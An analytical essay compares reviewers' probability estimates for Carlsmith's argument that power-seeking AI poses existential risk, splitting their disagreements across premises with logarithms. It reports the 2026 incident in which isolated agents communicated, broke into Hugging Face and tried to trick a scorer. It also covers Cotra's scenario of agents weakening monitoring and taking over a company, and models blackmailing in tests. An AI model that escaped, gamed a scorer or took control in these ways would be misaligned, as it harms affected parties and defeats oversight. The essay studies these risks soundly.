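Eleven of the twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report estimated the probability of the same event, by the same date, from the same six premises. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002% to 65%. Differences in how the argument is divided can't explain that range, although the reviewers may have read the wording differently.

The table lists their answers, along with Carlsmith's original numbers. The twelfth, Soares, worked mainly from the three-premise version.

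| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment much harder | 4. High-impact power-seeking | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| **Carlsmith** | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
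| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous academic | Over 99% | 50% | None | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

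Levinstein, Tarsney, Thorstad and Wallace are philosophers, and Nanda studies the inner workings of neural networks. The anonymous academic, a computer scientist, may have misunderstood premise 6. Even without the two lowest totals, the highest total is about 160 times the lowest remaining one.

Similar totals can also hide large disagreements. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the total at 2%. Wallace doubts anyone will be able to build APS systems by 2070, but thinks misaligned ones would almost certainly do enormous damage. The engineer is nearly sure people will be able to build them by then and thinks alignment will be hard, but expects early warnings and corrections to prevent a trillion-dollar failure. Of the five premises they both answered, they nearly agree only on premise 5, and their disagreements on the other four happen to cancel out.

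### Splitting a gap between the premises

It is possible to work out how much each premise contributes to the gap between two people. Each total is a product, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If one person's credences are *a*₁ to *a*₆, with product A, and the other's are *b*₁ to *b*₆, with product B, then

ln(A/B) = ln(*a*₁/*b*₁) + ln(*a*₂/*b*₂) + … + ln(*a*₆/*b*₆)

Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, which is 8.5 times Carlsmith's 5.1%. (His stated 65% includes a deliberate correction, so it can't be split in this way.)

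| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Ratio | Logarithm of the ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.17 | 8% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.13 | 0.12 | 6% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 75% | 1.88 | 0.63 | 29% |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 65% | 90% | 1.38 | 0.33 | 15% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 2.38 | 0.86 | 40% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 1.03 | 0.03 | 1% |
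| All six | 5.1% | 44% | 8.5 | 2.14 | 100% |

Each of Kokotajlo's answers is less than two and a half times Carlsmith's, and on average they are 1.43 times as high. Multiplied across six premises, these differences make his overall estimate about 8.5 times as high.

Ratios are more useful than percentage points for this comparison, because the same disagreement can look small or large in percentage points depending on whose estimate changes. If Carlsmith adopted Kokotajlo's 95% for premise 5, his total would rise by 7 points. If Kokotajlo adopted Carlsmith's 40%, his product would fall by 25 points. The ratio is 2.4 in both cases.

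Merging premises combines their shares of the gap between two people's estimates but doesn't change the gap itself. Carlsmith's credences in the last three premises multiply to 24.7%, and Kokotajlo's multiply to 83.8%. The ratio between these products accounts for 57% of the gap, which is the sum of the three premises' separate shares. The overall estimates still differ by a factor of 8.5.

Moving a boundary between premises also changes each premise's share of the gap. If the damage threshold falls to $100 billion, a forecaster with Carlsmith's beliefs would give 80% for premise 4 and 32.5% for premise 5. Suppose Kokotajlo's answer to premise 4 would rise from 90% to 92%, so that his answer to premise 5 falls to about 93%. Premise 5 would then account for 49% of the gap and premise 4 for 7%. The safer conclusion is that more than half of their disagreement concerns what happens once people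 can build misaligned systems that look attractive to deploy. Saying that they disagree most about disempowerment would be a bit misleading, because that depends partly on where Carlsmith drew an arbitrary line.

The next table compares five reviewers with Carlsmith. A negative share means that the reviewer's answer to that premise made the gap smaller.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Aschenbrenner | Garfinkel | Thorstad |
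|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, relative to Carlsmith's | 8.5 times | 5.8 times | 1/10 | 1/13 | 1/233,000 |
| 1. Feasible | 8% | 0% | 42% | 30% | −1% |
| 2. Incentives | 6% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 29% | 36% | 0% | 39% | 48% |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 15% | 18% | 0% | 10% | 6% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 39% | 30% | 11% | 35% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 1% | 0% | 28% | 9% | 0% |

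Kokotajlo and Lifland are more worried than Carlsmith mostly because of premises 3 and 5. The same two premises account for over four fifths of the gap between Thorstad and Carlsmith. If Thorstad adopted Carlsmith's probabilities for both and kept his own for the other premises, his overall estimate would rise 32,000-fold, to 0.7%. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel also expect APS systems to take longer.

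On the three-premise version, Soares gives 85% for feasibility, 95% for alignment difficulty and 95% for catastrophe, while Carlsmith gives 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares's overall estimate of 77% is 17 times Carlsmith's. The first premise accounts for 9% of the gap, the second for 35% and the third for 55%. Soares's quick answers to the six premises were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, and the last three premises account for 50% of the gap there. So his main disagreement with Carlsmith is over roughly the same part of the argument in both versions.

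### Would people react in time?

Kokotajlo thinks a lot of optimism about AI depends on warning shots, smaller disasters that alert people to the danger, and he sees many ways a suitable one might never come. Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that people would waste a warning shot even if they got one. He calls COVID-19 a 10-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics. He predicted that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although only a handful of academics had a stake in it. He expects companies with huge profits at stake to defend AI research much harder.

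On Open Philanthropy's reviewer form, Aschenbrenner draws the opposite lesson from the same pandemic. Regulators halted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine because of extremely rare side effects. No country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately infected volunteers, though these might have made vaccines available at least six months sooner. He concludes that societies are far too cautious about new technology and would take extraordinary steps to shut down AI systems that went wrong.

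Both could be right about the pandemic, because regulators acted quickly against a particular product with a known side effect, while governments did little about research whose harms were still hypothetical. The reaction to an AI disaster may depend on which of these cases it resembles. It may be quicker if people can trace the damage to a system they know how to switch off.

Carlsmith found the example of virus research fairly compelling, but he also points to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, much smaller disasters that had a large effect on nuclear power. He imagines a rogue system that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before humans regain control. He expects this would lead to research bans, and perhaps to countries threatening to bomb one another's computing clusters. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough, but he thinks it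 is very unlikely because few systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone. So they disagree here more about what AI systems could do than about how society would respond.

### How easily could AI gain decisive power?

Soares sees few possible outcomes between a trillion dollars of damage and human extinction, because thinking can suddenly become much more useful as its quality improves. He says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. If AI systems improve quickly past the equivalent of childhood, developers may go from harmless systems to one with a decisive strategic advantage (enough of a lead to overpower everyone else). His main example is a system that designs nanomachines, hires people online to make the first components, and kills everyone at the same moment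 once the machines have spread.

Carlsmith finds the comparison with six-year-olds more convincing than Soares's other arguments for sudden jumps. But he notes that many technologies work poorly at first and improve gradually. The first aeroplanes, in 1903, flew only a few hundred feet. He also finds it harder to see how a sudden takeover would happen without nanotechnology, engineered diseases or almost unlimited hacking.

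Aschenbrenner halves Carlsmith's number for premise 5, mainly because he expects many advanced AI systems to keep one another in check. He argues that competition with other countries has contained China, which he considers a badly misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He adds that a rogue system would need a large share of the world's computing power, so the US Navy could stop its chip shipments and missiles could destroy its data centres.

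Carlsmith replies that chimpanzees have almost no power, even though no single human rules the world and humans constantly compete with one another. A group of misaligned AI systems could likewise balance one another while humans fell far behind all of them. Competition protects people only if they have equally capable AI on their side, and if nobody knows how to align such systems, everyone's will be misaligned. This seems to me a good answer to the claim that competition alone would protect people. It doesn't show that humans would fall behind, however, and Aschenbrenner expects narrower AI tools to help them keep up.

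The speed of AI progress affects several premises at once. Fast progress leaves less time to solve alignment, which raises the probability of premise 3, and makes a failure harder to contain, which raises the probabilities of premises 4 and 5. The logarithms therefore divide a disagreement between premises without separating its causes. Carlsmith attributes his gap with Soares to giving more weight to optimistic possibilities on many questions, including the speed of progress, the ease of alignment and the competence of institutions. Each gives him some reason to doubt a premise that Soares puts above 90%, and together these doubts lower his overall estimate.

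### Can training select against power-seeking?

Garfinkel calls premise 3 the most important point of disagreement and gives it 15%. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, he imagines a toy car that can start its engine or leave it off. Starting the engine opens up far more possible futures, so it is the best first move for nearly any goal about where the car ends up. But if people penalised the car whenever the engine started, it would soon learn to leave the engine off. Giving the car a hundred more speeds would make starting the engine useful for even more goals, but training the car not to start it would be just as easy.

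Real systems would face many kinds of harmful action, and might learn the wrong lesson from penalties. A robot that learns to avoid doors marked EXIT in green might still go through one marked in red. Garfinkel accepts this, but thinks it would take an extremely large failure of this kind for a system to try to conquer the world after trainers had consistently penalised violence and coercion. He compares such a system to exploding trousers. Anyone could make them by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers produces them by accident. He considers it an open question whether an AI catastrophe is more like exploding trousers or a plane crash.

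Carlsmith worries more that trainers will reward good behaviour done for bad reasons than that they will reward visibly bad behaviour. A system that planned to seize power later might behave well during training, and each reward would then strengthen the planning too. He also worries about loopholes, such as a system that has learned not to kill people but freezes them instead. But he agrees that training directly against power-seeking might work, and calls it one of his main sources of optimism. The two estimates for this premise, 40% and 15%, seem to differ largely because of disagreement about how likely systems are to deceive their trainers by behaving well.

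Soares arrives at 95% for a different reason, which is that he thinks alignment only has to be too hard to finish in the time between one developer building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one. He doesn't expect it to be harder than any technical problem humanity has faced. He can imagine a company that notices its system planning to kill everyone, retrains it until the plans no longer appear, and carries on. Carlsmith expects a much stronger reaction to such plans. He also expects developers to have years of experience with somewhat weaker systems, which would show them what goes wrong. Much of the disagreement under "alignment difficulty" is therefore about how much time developers will have and how institutions will react.

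### Does almost every goal favour power?

Thorstad gives premise 3 a probability of 0.1%, and that one answer accounts for nearly half of his gap with Carlsmith. His review asked for a better positive argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals all give an agent reason to seek power. Thorstad's 2026 paper separates three claims:

1. Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
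2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but many authors defend only the first. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

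He then examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simple version, an agent can shut itself down for good or enter one of two rooms, each containing several states it can move between. Of all the ways to distribute a set of rewards among the states, including shutdown, more favour entering a room than shutting down, because a room has more states that might receive the best reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that most goals therefore give an agent reason to avoid shutdown.

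Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things like counting sheep. By the same counting argument, most goals would now favour Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to remove. A sophisticated agent would presumably see that Dreamland is just another form of shutdown, but then we can infer little about what agents will do from the number of available states. An agent also acts on the goals it has, and even if most shuffled versions of those goals would favour survival, it doesn't follow that training is likely to produce one of those versions.

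Thorstad published an earlier version of this argument in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and Tarsney replied to it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). As a reviewer, Tarsney gave premise 3 a probability of 50%. He finds at least some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may not predict much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they offer. He thinks the critics have shown that the claim lacks support, but not that it is false.

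That difference greatly affects the estimate. Someone who started at 50% and then rejected every argument for premise 3 would return to 50%. To reach 0.1%, they would need evidence against the premise or a very low starting point. Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs a strong argument, which is a reason to start low, but his paper doesn't show that the starting point should be anywhere near 0.1%. He does offer some evidence against severe misalignment. For example, he told the language model GPT-4o to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, and it refused on moral grounds. Carlsmith would presumably answer that a model might refuse because it has good values or because it plans to look good, and that we can't tell which from a conversation.

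*The Veto Variable* (2026) gives another argument that agents would have a reason to avoid shutdown, and this one doesn't depend on counting goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, an agent that humans shut down early will achieve less of it, so the agent has a reason to see the human power to override it as a drawback, even if it has nothing against humans. This avoids the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's objection that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent towards such behaviour. But the drawback may be small compared with other things the agent cares about, as in Thorstad's example of the bank, so the argument still doesn't establish the third claim.

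Carlsmith has since described his discussion of instrumental convergence as one of the weakest parts of the report. He now thinks the argument is fairly straightforward only for systems that could take over very easily and in many ways. For weaker systems, he sees several difficulties that become more worrying as takeover becomes easier. Anyone who shares this view has to judge how easily AI systems could gain decisive power in order to assess premise 3.

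### Disagreements about values

Premise 6 explains little of the spread, though it is where a disagreement about values would most obviously appear. Without the academic who may have misread it, the answers range from 50% to 98%, so replacing the lowest answer with the highest would only about double an overall estimate. For premise 5, the highest answer is nearly five times the lowest, even without Thorstad and the academic.

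Aschenbrenner's 50% is the lowest of these answers. His reasoning is partly about values and partly a prediction about which systems would succeed in taking over. He expects people to fight hard against a system with terrible goals and probably win, so a system they do let take over is more likely to be only slightly misaligned, such as one that maximises GDP but neglects opera. Carlsmith disagrees with this prediction because he thinks that in most cases people would want to stop the takeover but be unable to.

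Aschenbrenner's other reason is that evolution, a crude process, still produced human morality. He sees no strong reason to expect worse values from AI training, so he halves the probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith doesn't expect intelligent systems to converge on the right values. He thinks what humans should pursue depends on what they happen to care about, and he doubts that a system trained to maximise clicks on a website would come to care about the same things. More evidence about training might narrow this disagreement, but it wouldn't settle whether values that differ from human ones can be better.

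Garfinkel, who gives premise 6 a probability of 75%, raises the possibility that losing power by accident might lead to a better future, because humans who stayed in control might enslave AI systems that deserve moral consideration or create ones with terrible experiences. Tarsney, who gives the premise 80%, similarly thinks it plausible that people will have wrongly refused to hand over power.

### Same wording, different readings

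Reviewers who answer the same question may interpret it differently, as Soares says he does. Instead of Carlsmith's APS systems, he considers AI systems that can carry out long and deep chains of thought, "sufficient for accessing the Scary Stuff", meaning abilities like designing nanotechnology or hacking almost anything. He calls his concept broader, and in some ways it is, since it doesn't require strategic awareness and he counts more kinds of reasoning as planning. But it is more demanding in another way, because an APS system could be superhuman at persuasion, say, without being able to build nanomachines.

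Soares describes more powerful systems than Carlsmith does, which affects which premises they appear to disagree on. More powerful systems should be less likely to exist by 2070 and more likely to cause a catastrophe if they do. Suppose Carlsmith would give such systems 40% for feasibility instead of 65%, and that he expects any catastrophe to involve one of them. If his total and his estimate for alignment stay the same, his estimate for the last premise must rise from 20% to 32.5%.

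| Premise | Soares | Carlsmith, for APS systems | Share of the gap | Carlsmith, for Soares's systems (invented) | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 85% | 65% | 9% | 40% | 27% |
| Alignment much harder | 95% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 20% | 55% | 32.5% | 38% |
| Total | 77% | 4.6% | | 4.6% | |

On these numbers, the two disagree much more about timing than their published answers suggest, and less about what happens after deployment. Soares makes a similar point about premises 2 and 3, saying that some apparent disagreement over whether misaligned systems would be catastrophic may really be about how hard alignment is. The factor of 17 between their totals doesn't change, as long as both have the same catastrophe in mind.

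People can also give the same probability for a premise and still disagree about it. Aschenbrenner accepts Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3, so that premise adds nothing to the gap between their final estimates. But he says the vast majority of his 40% consists of systems that are only subtly misaligned, while Carlsmith worries mainly about systems whose goals have little to do with what humans value. This disagreement affects their numbers only in the later premises.

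Aschenbrenner's reading of premise 5 may also have lowered his total. He says he mostly counted only catastrophic disempowerment there. He then gives premise 6, that disempowerment is a catastrophe, a 50% chance, which may subtract the harmless cases twice. If premise 5 already excludes all of them, premise 6 should be close to 100%, and his total should be about 1% instead of 0.5%.

Garfinkel wasn't sure what counts as PS-misaligned and assumed that the misalignment had to be fairly serious, which could explain part of his low estimate for premise 3. But more serious misalignment is more likely to do great damage and lead to disempowerment, so if he otherwise agreed with Carlsmith, his estimates for premises 4 and 5 should be higher than Carlsmith's. Both are lower, which suggests that he really is more optimistic.

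## Where does new evidence fall in each breakdown?

Most of these estimates date from 2021 to 2023, and AI has changed a lot since then. New evidence should change a coherent forecaster's overall estimate by the same amount in every correct breakdown, but people tend to update one premise at a time. Evidence that bears on one premise in one breakdown may bear on three in another, or on none.

### Granting the first two premises

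Carlsmith's first premise, that people can build APS systems at an affordable cost, looks close to true as of late 2026. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes hundreds of agents dividing research projects between them, with some risking failure at their own task to gather information for the rest. These agents could clearly make and carry out plans. Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring real power includes both hacking and scientific research, and AI has recently made major breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science. Strategic awareness is harder to judge. The agents understood that access to other computers would help them, but they were planning how to pass a test, and they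 misunderstood how it was scored.

Premise 2, on strong incentives, is easier to accept. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith expects efforts to make superintelligence safe to take place amid "unprecedented commercial and geopolitical pressures". Someone might still put the premise's probability a few percentage points below 100%, in case systems without full strategic awareness turn out to be better for most work.

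Setting both premises to 100% leaves the product of the other four.

| | Premises 1 and 2 together | Original product | Product with 1 and 2 granted | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 69% | 44% | 63% | 1.4 times |
| Lifland | 59% | 30% | 51% | 1.7 times |
| Nanda | 33% | 9% | 28% | 3.1 times |
| Levinstein | 49% | 11% | 23% | 2.1 times |
| Wallace | 8% | 1.7% | 21% | 12.5 times |
| **Carlsmith** | 52% | 5.1% | 10% | 1.9 times |
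| Tarsney | 44% | 3.5% | 8% | 2.3 times |
| Anonymous engineer | 45% | 2.3% | 5% | 2.2 times |
| Aschenbrenner | 20% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 5 times |
| Garfinkel | 24% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 4.2 times |
| Thorstad | 15% | 0.00002% | 0.00015% | 6.7 times |

Wallace's estimate changes the most, from a third of Carlsmith's total to twice that total. Wallace gave no answer for premise 6, so the 21% is an estimate for disempowerment. Kokotajlo's product was 26 times Wallace's and is now three times as high. Wallace and the engineer both started at about 2%, but their estimates now differ by a factor of four because the engineer's optimism was about early warnings and corrections.

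Most of the other gaps remain. Kokotajlo's product goes from 8.5 to 6.4 times Carlsmith's, and from 107 to 37 times Garfinkel's. Lifland's is still more than five times Carlsmith's, and Carlsmith's is still about 67,000 times Thorstad's.

These increases don't show that anyone was wrong in 2021. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace about a boat on a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%. A coherent forecaster can predict becoming more worried, but the chance that a credence will multiply by *x* should never exceed 1 in *x*. Carlsmith's numbers fit this rule exactly. He gave the first two premises a 52% chance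 of both being true, and granting them multiplies his total by 1/0.52, or 1.92.

### The same news in other breakdowns

In Carlsmith's three-premise version, feasibility is the only premise that obviously matches the news. Setting it to 100% gives 35% × 20% = 7%, well short of the 9.9% from the six premises. The news about incentives has gone missing, because incentives have no premise of their own. With weak incentives ruled out, the alignment premise should go back up from 35% to 40%, and the last premise should become 24.7%, as in the longer version. Then 40% × 24.7% gives 9.9% again. (Part of the shortfall was there already, since his 20% was slightly too low.)

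Estimates based on survival stories change less. The agents of 2026 make Cappelen and colleagues' first layer, a technical plateau, less likely but don't rule it out. If their moderate optimist lowered the chance of a plateau from 50% to 20%, P(doom) would rise from 6.25% to 10%. Strong incentives make the second layer, a ban, harder to achieve but don't establish that it has failed. Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional doesn't change, because it already assumes that somebody builds superhuman AI.

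### Arrival in 2026 and arrival by 2070

The recalculation assumes that the reviewers would give the same answers to premises 3 to 6 whether APS systems arrived in 2026 or in 2069, which is probably false. In explaining his 40% for premise 3, Carlsmith says that "50 years is a long time to make progress" on controlling AI systems' objectives. Suppose his 40% is an average of 55% if the systems come early and 35% if they come late, with a 25% chance of early arrival. Once the systems have come early, he should use 55%, and his total becomes 13.6% instead of 9.9%.

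Early arrival also leaves 44 years in which something can go wrong before the deadline, which should raise the probabilities of premises 4 and 5. But it could reduce the risk if the first APS systems barely qualify and people have years to learn from their failures before much stronger ones exist.

The approximation is worst for reviewers who thought early arrival unlikely. Wallace suspected that people would need to understand AI systems' goals to build APS systems, and doubted that developers would instil goals through anything as crude as training data. That was presumably a reason for giving premise 3 only 30%. If APS systems have instead come out of large-scale training that nobody fully understands, that reason no longer applies. With premise 3 at 60%, Wallace's total would be 43%. Kokotajlo's answers need much less adjustment, because his median date for APS systems was already 2030.

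### Carlsmith's revised total

Granting two premises raises Carlsmith's estimate to about 10%. In May 2022 he announced that his estimate had risen above 10%, but the similarity between the two figures is a coincidence. His 2023 essay explains that he realised soon after publishing the report that 5% was too low. He had given APS systems a 65% chance of arriving, so his total implied that humanity had about a 92% chance of being fine if they did arrive. When he imagined facing machines that were better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be "more than 8% scared".

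So Carlsmith places the error somewhere after premise 1 but doesn't say where. If feasibility stays at 65%, certainty about incentives would raise the total only to 6.4%, and certainty about premise 4 only to 7.9%. To reach 10% by changing a single premise, he would have to raise premise 3 or premise 5 from 40% to about 78%. (The increase could be a bit smaller if the new total includes scenarios that don't fit his premises.) It seems more likely that he changed the probabilities of several premises.

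Carlsmith's explanation resembles a comparison of two judgments by the same person. His last five premises multiplied to 7.9%, which seemed too low when he thought about the same conditional risk directly. Critics of long chains of premises would expect this, but Carlsmith thinks it happened because the danger hadn't felt real to him while it was abstract and far away. A three-premise argument could have the same problem.

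In November 2025, having just left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Carlsmith wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He gave no deadline and no probabilities for individual premises, so we can't tell from the statement whether his estimate has risen since 2022. He comes closest to naming a premise when he discusses alignment. He had spent much of the year writing up the most promising plan he could find, which amounts to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem, and doing so made him more pessimistic. That would most naturally raise his probability for premise 3.

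### The break-in at Hugging Face

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, discovered a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. METR looked mostly at a single week and relied heavily on AI tools to read the long transcripts, so it may have missed some activity.

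In the six-premise breakdown, this evidence bears most directly on premise 3. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, which suggests misalignment more than incompetence. Carlsmith's report lists behaviour that would be worrying in early systems, including breaking out of contained environments, getting unauthorised access to resources and manipulating reward channels. The agents did the first two and tried hard to do the third. But premise 3 is about systems that look attractive to deploy, and according to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it didn't intend to release. If such a system escapes and gains influence in the world, Carlsmith calls this "unintentional deployment", and a catastrophe that began this way could belong in the remainder.

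How much the incident should raise premise 3 depends on where a forecaster starts. Suppose it was twice as likely to happen if alignment is much harder than misalignment. That doubles the odds of the premise:

- Garfinkel's 15% becomes 26%, and his total, with the first two premises granted, rises from 1.7% to 2.9%.
- Carlsmith's 40% becomes 57%, and his total rises from 9.9% to 14.1%.
- Kokotajlo's 75% becomes 86%, and his total rises from 63% to 72%.

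The incident caused far less than a trillion dollars in damage, so it doesn't make premise 4 true. Whether it makes premise 4 more probable depends on how one interprets it. One interpretation is that a safeguard failed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking another company. If developers can miss something on that scale, a trillion-dollar failure looks more likely. But there is little independent evidence about the safeguards. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in a summary of the *Brief independent investigation* that their agreement with OpenAI left the effectiveness of safeguards out of scope.

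On the other reading, the break-in was a useful warning. Carlsmith doubts premise 4 partly because of warnings like this. If he raised premise 3 to 57% because of the incident and lowered premise 4 from 65% to about 46% because of the response, his total would be back at 9.9%. But he also explains why warnings may not be enough. Penalising a system for lying may teach it to tell only lies that nobody will detect. More capable systems may give fewer warnings because they can better predict which misbehaviour people will notice. Some developers may also continue despite the warnings.

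Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, shares the second worry. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which gives her personal view, she calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last clear one. She thinks agents will likely be able to establish a hidden presence inside an AI company within six months. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take control of the company, while governments and armies come to depend on its systems.

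The takeover Cotra describes could be a quiet one that the six premises miss. Suppose a forecaster with Carlsmith's original numbers accepts Cotra's argument and adds a 2% chance of such a takeover by 2070. The six-premise product stays at 5.1%, and the extra risk goes into the remainder. The same 2% raises the three-premise total from 4.6% to 6.6%, because that version has no damage threshold and its last premise rises from 20% to 29%.

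In the survival stories, the failure makes survival through alignment or oversight less likely, but it also serves as a warning that makes a cultural plateau more likely. These agents got past the safeguards and did limited harm, unlike the system in Cappelen and colleagues' story of a near miss, so this incident seems more likely to prompt restrictions.

### Alignment training that carries over

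Two months before the break-in, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reported more encouraging results from Anthropic. The study tested models in fictional situations where blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime would help the model achieve its goal. Training one model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced its misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also included careful ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. Most surprisingly, training the model on conversations in which it advised a user facing a dilemma worked as well as the best training on test-like situations, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

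This result is easier to place than the break-in because each breakdown has one main place for it: premise 3 in the six-premise version, premise 2 in the three-premise version, and the alignment layer in the layered version. If someone lowers their probability that alignment fails by an eighth because of this result, their total falls by an eighth in every version. Carlsmith's 9.9% becomes 8.6%, and the moderate optimist's 6.25% becomes 5.5%.

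A less favourable finding is that training directly on situations like the test improved the test score without improving results on separate audits. A model that passes its tests and misbehaves elsewhere is the kind of system that Carlsmith worries will look attractive to deploy. Kutasov and colleagues therefore found ways that need few resources to make progress toward both kinds of system that premise 3 compares.

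Their result also doesn't offset the evidence from the break-in. They don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating, which is closer to what OpenAI's agents were doing. They have no systematic evidence about how the methods will work as models become more capable, and they describe aligning superintelligent AI as an unsolved problem.

| Evidence | Six premises | Three premises | Survival layers |
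|---|---|---|---|
| Capable agents in 2026 | Raises 1 and 2 | Raises 1; should also raise 2 and 3 | Weakens technical plateau |
| Break-in as a failed safeguard | Raises 3, 4 and 5, and the remainder | Raises 2 and 3 | Weakens alignment and oversight |
| Break-in as a warning | Lowers 4 and 5 | Lowers 3 | Strengthens cultural plateau |
| Training that carries over | Lowers 3 | Lowers 2 | Strengthens alignment |

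### A list scored twice

In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a forecaster rescored a list of eleven claims after the events of mid-2026, having first scored it a year earlier. Any one of the claims would be a reason not to expect doom. The total rose from 37.5% to 42.2% before any adjustment for other people's opinions.

The incidents made the forecaster less hopeful that intelligence brings moral goodness, because AI systems had done things they admitted were wrong. But the estimated chance that humans would identify and stop a misaligned AGI rose to 30%, because people were paying attention to the incidents as warnings. The estimate of whether alignment is tractable didn't change. The probability of a narrow escape roughly doubled, from about 7% to 15%, a much larger relative change than in the total.

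The forecaster's final estimate rose far more, from 3.38% to 17.42%, mostly because the method changed. The previous year, the forecaster had discounted the result from the list by more than a factor of ten, partly out of deference to AI developers and government officials. The new estimate is a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on superforecasters' median of 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 40% on the forecaster's own 42.2%. With the previous year's discount, the new scores would have produced a final estimate of only about 4%.
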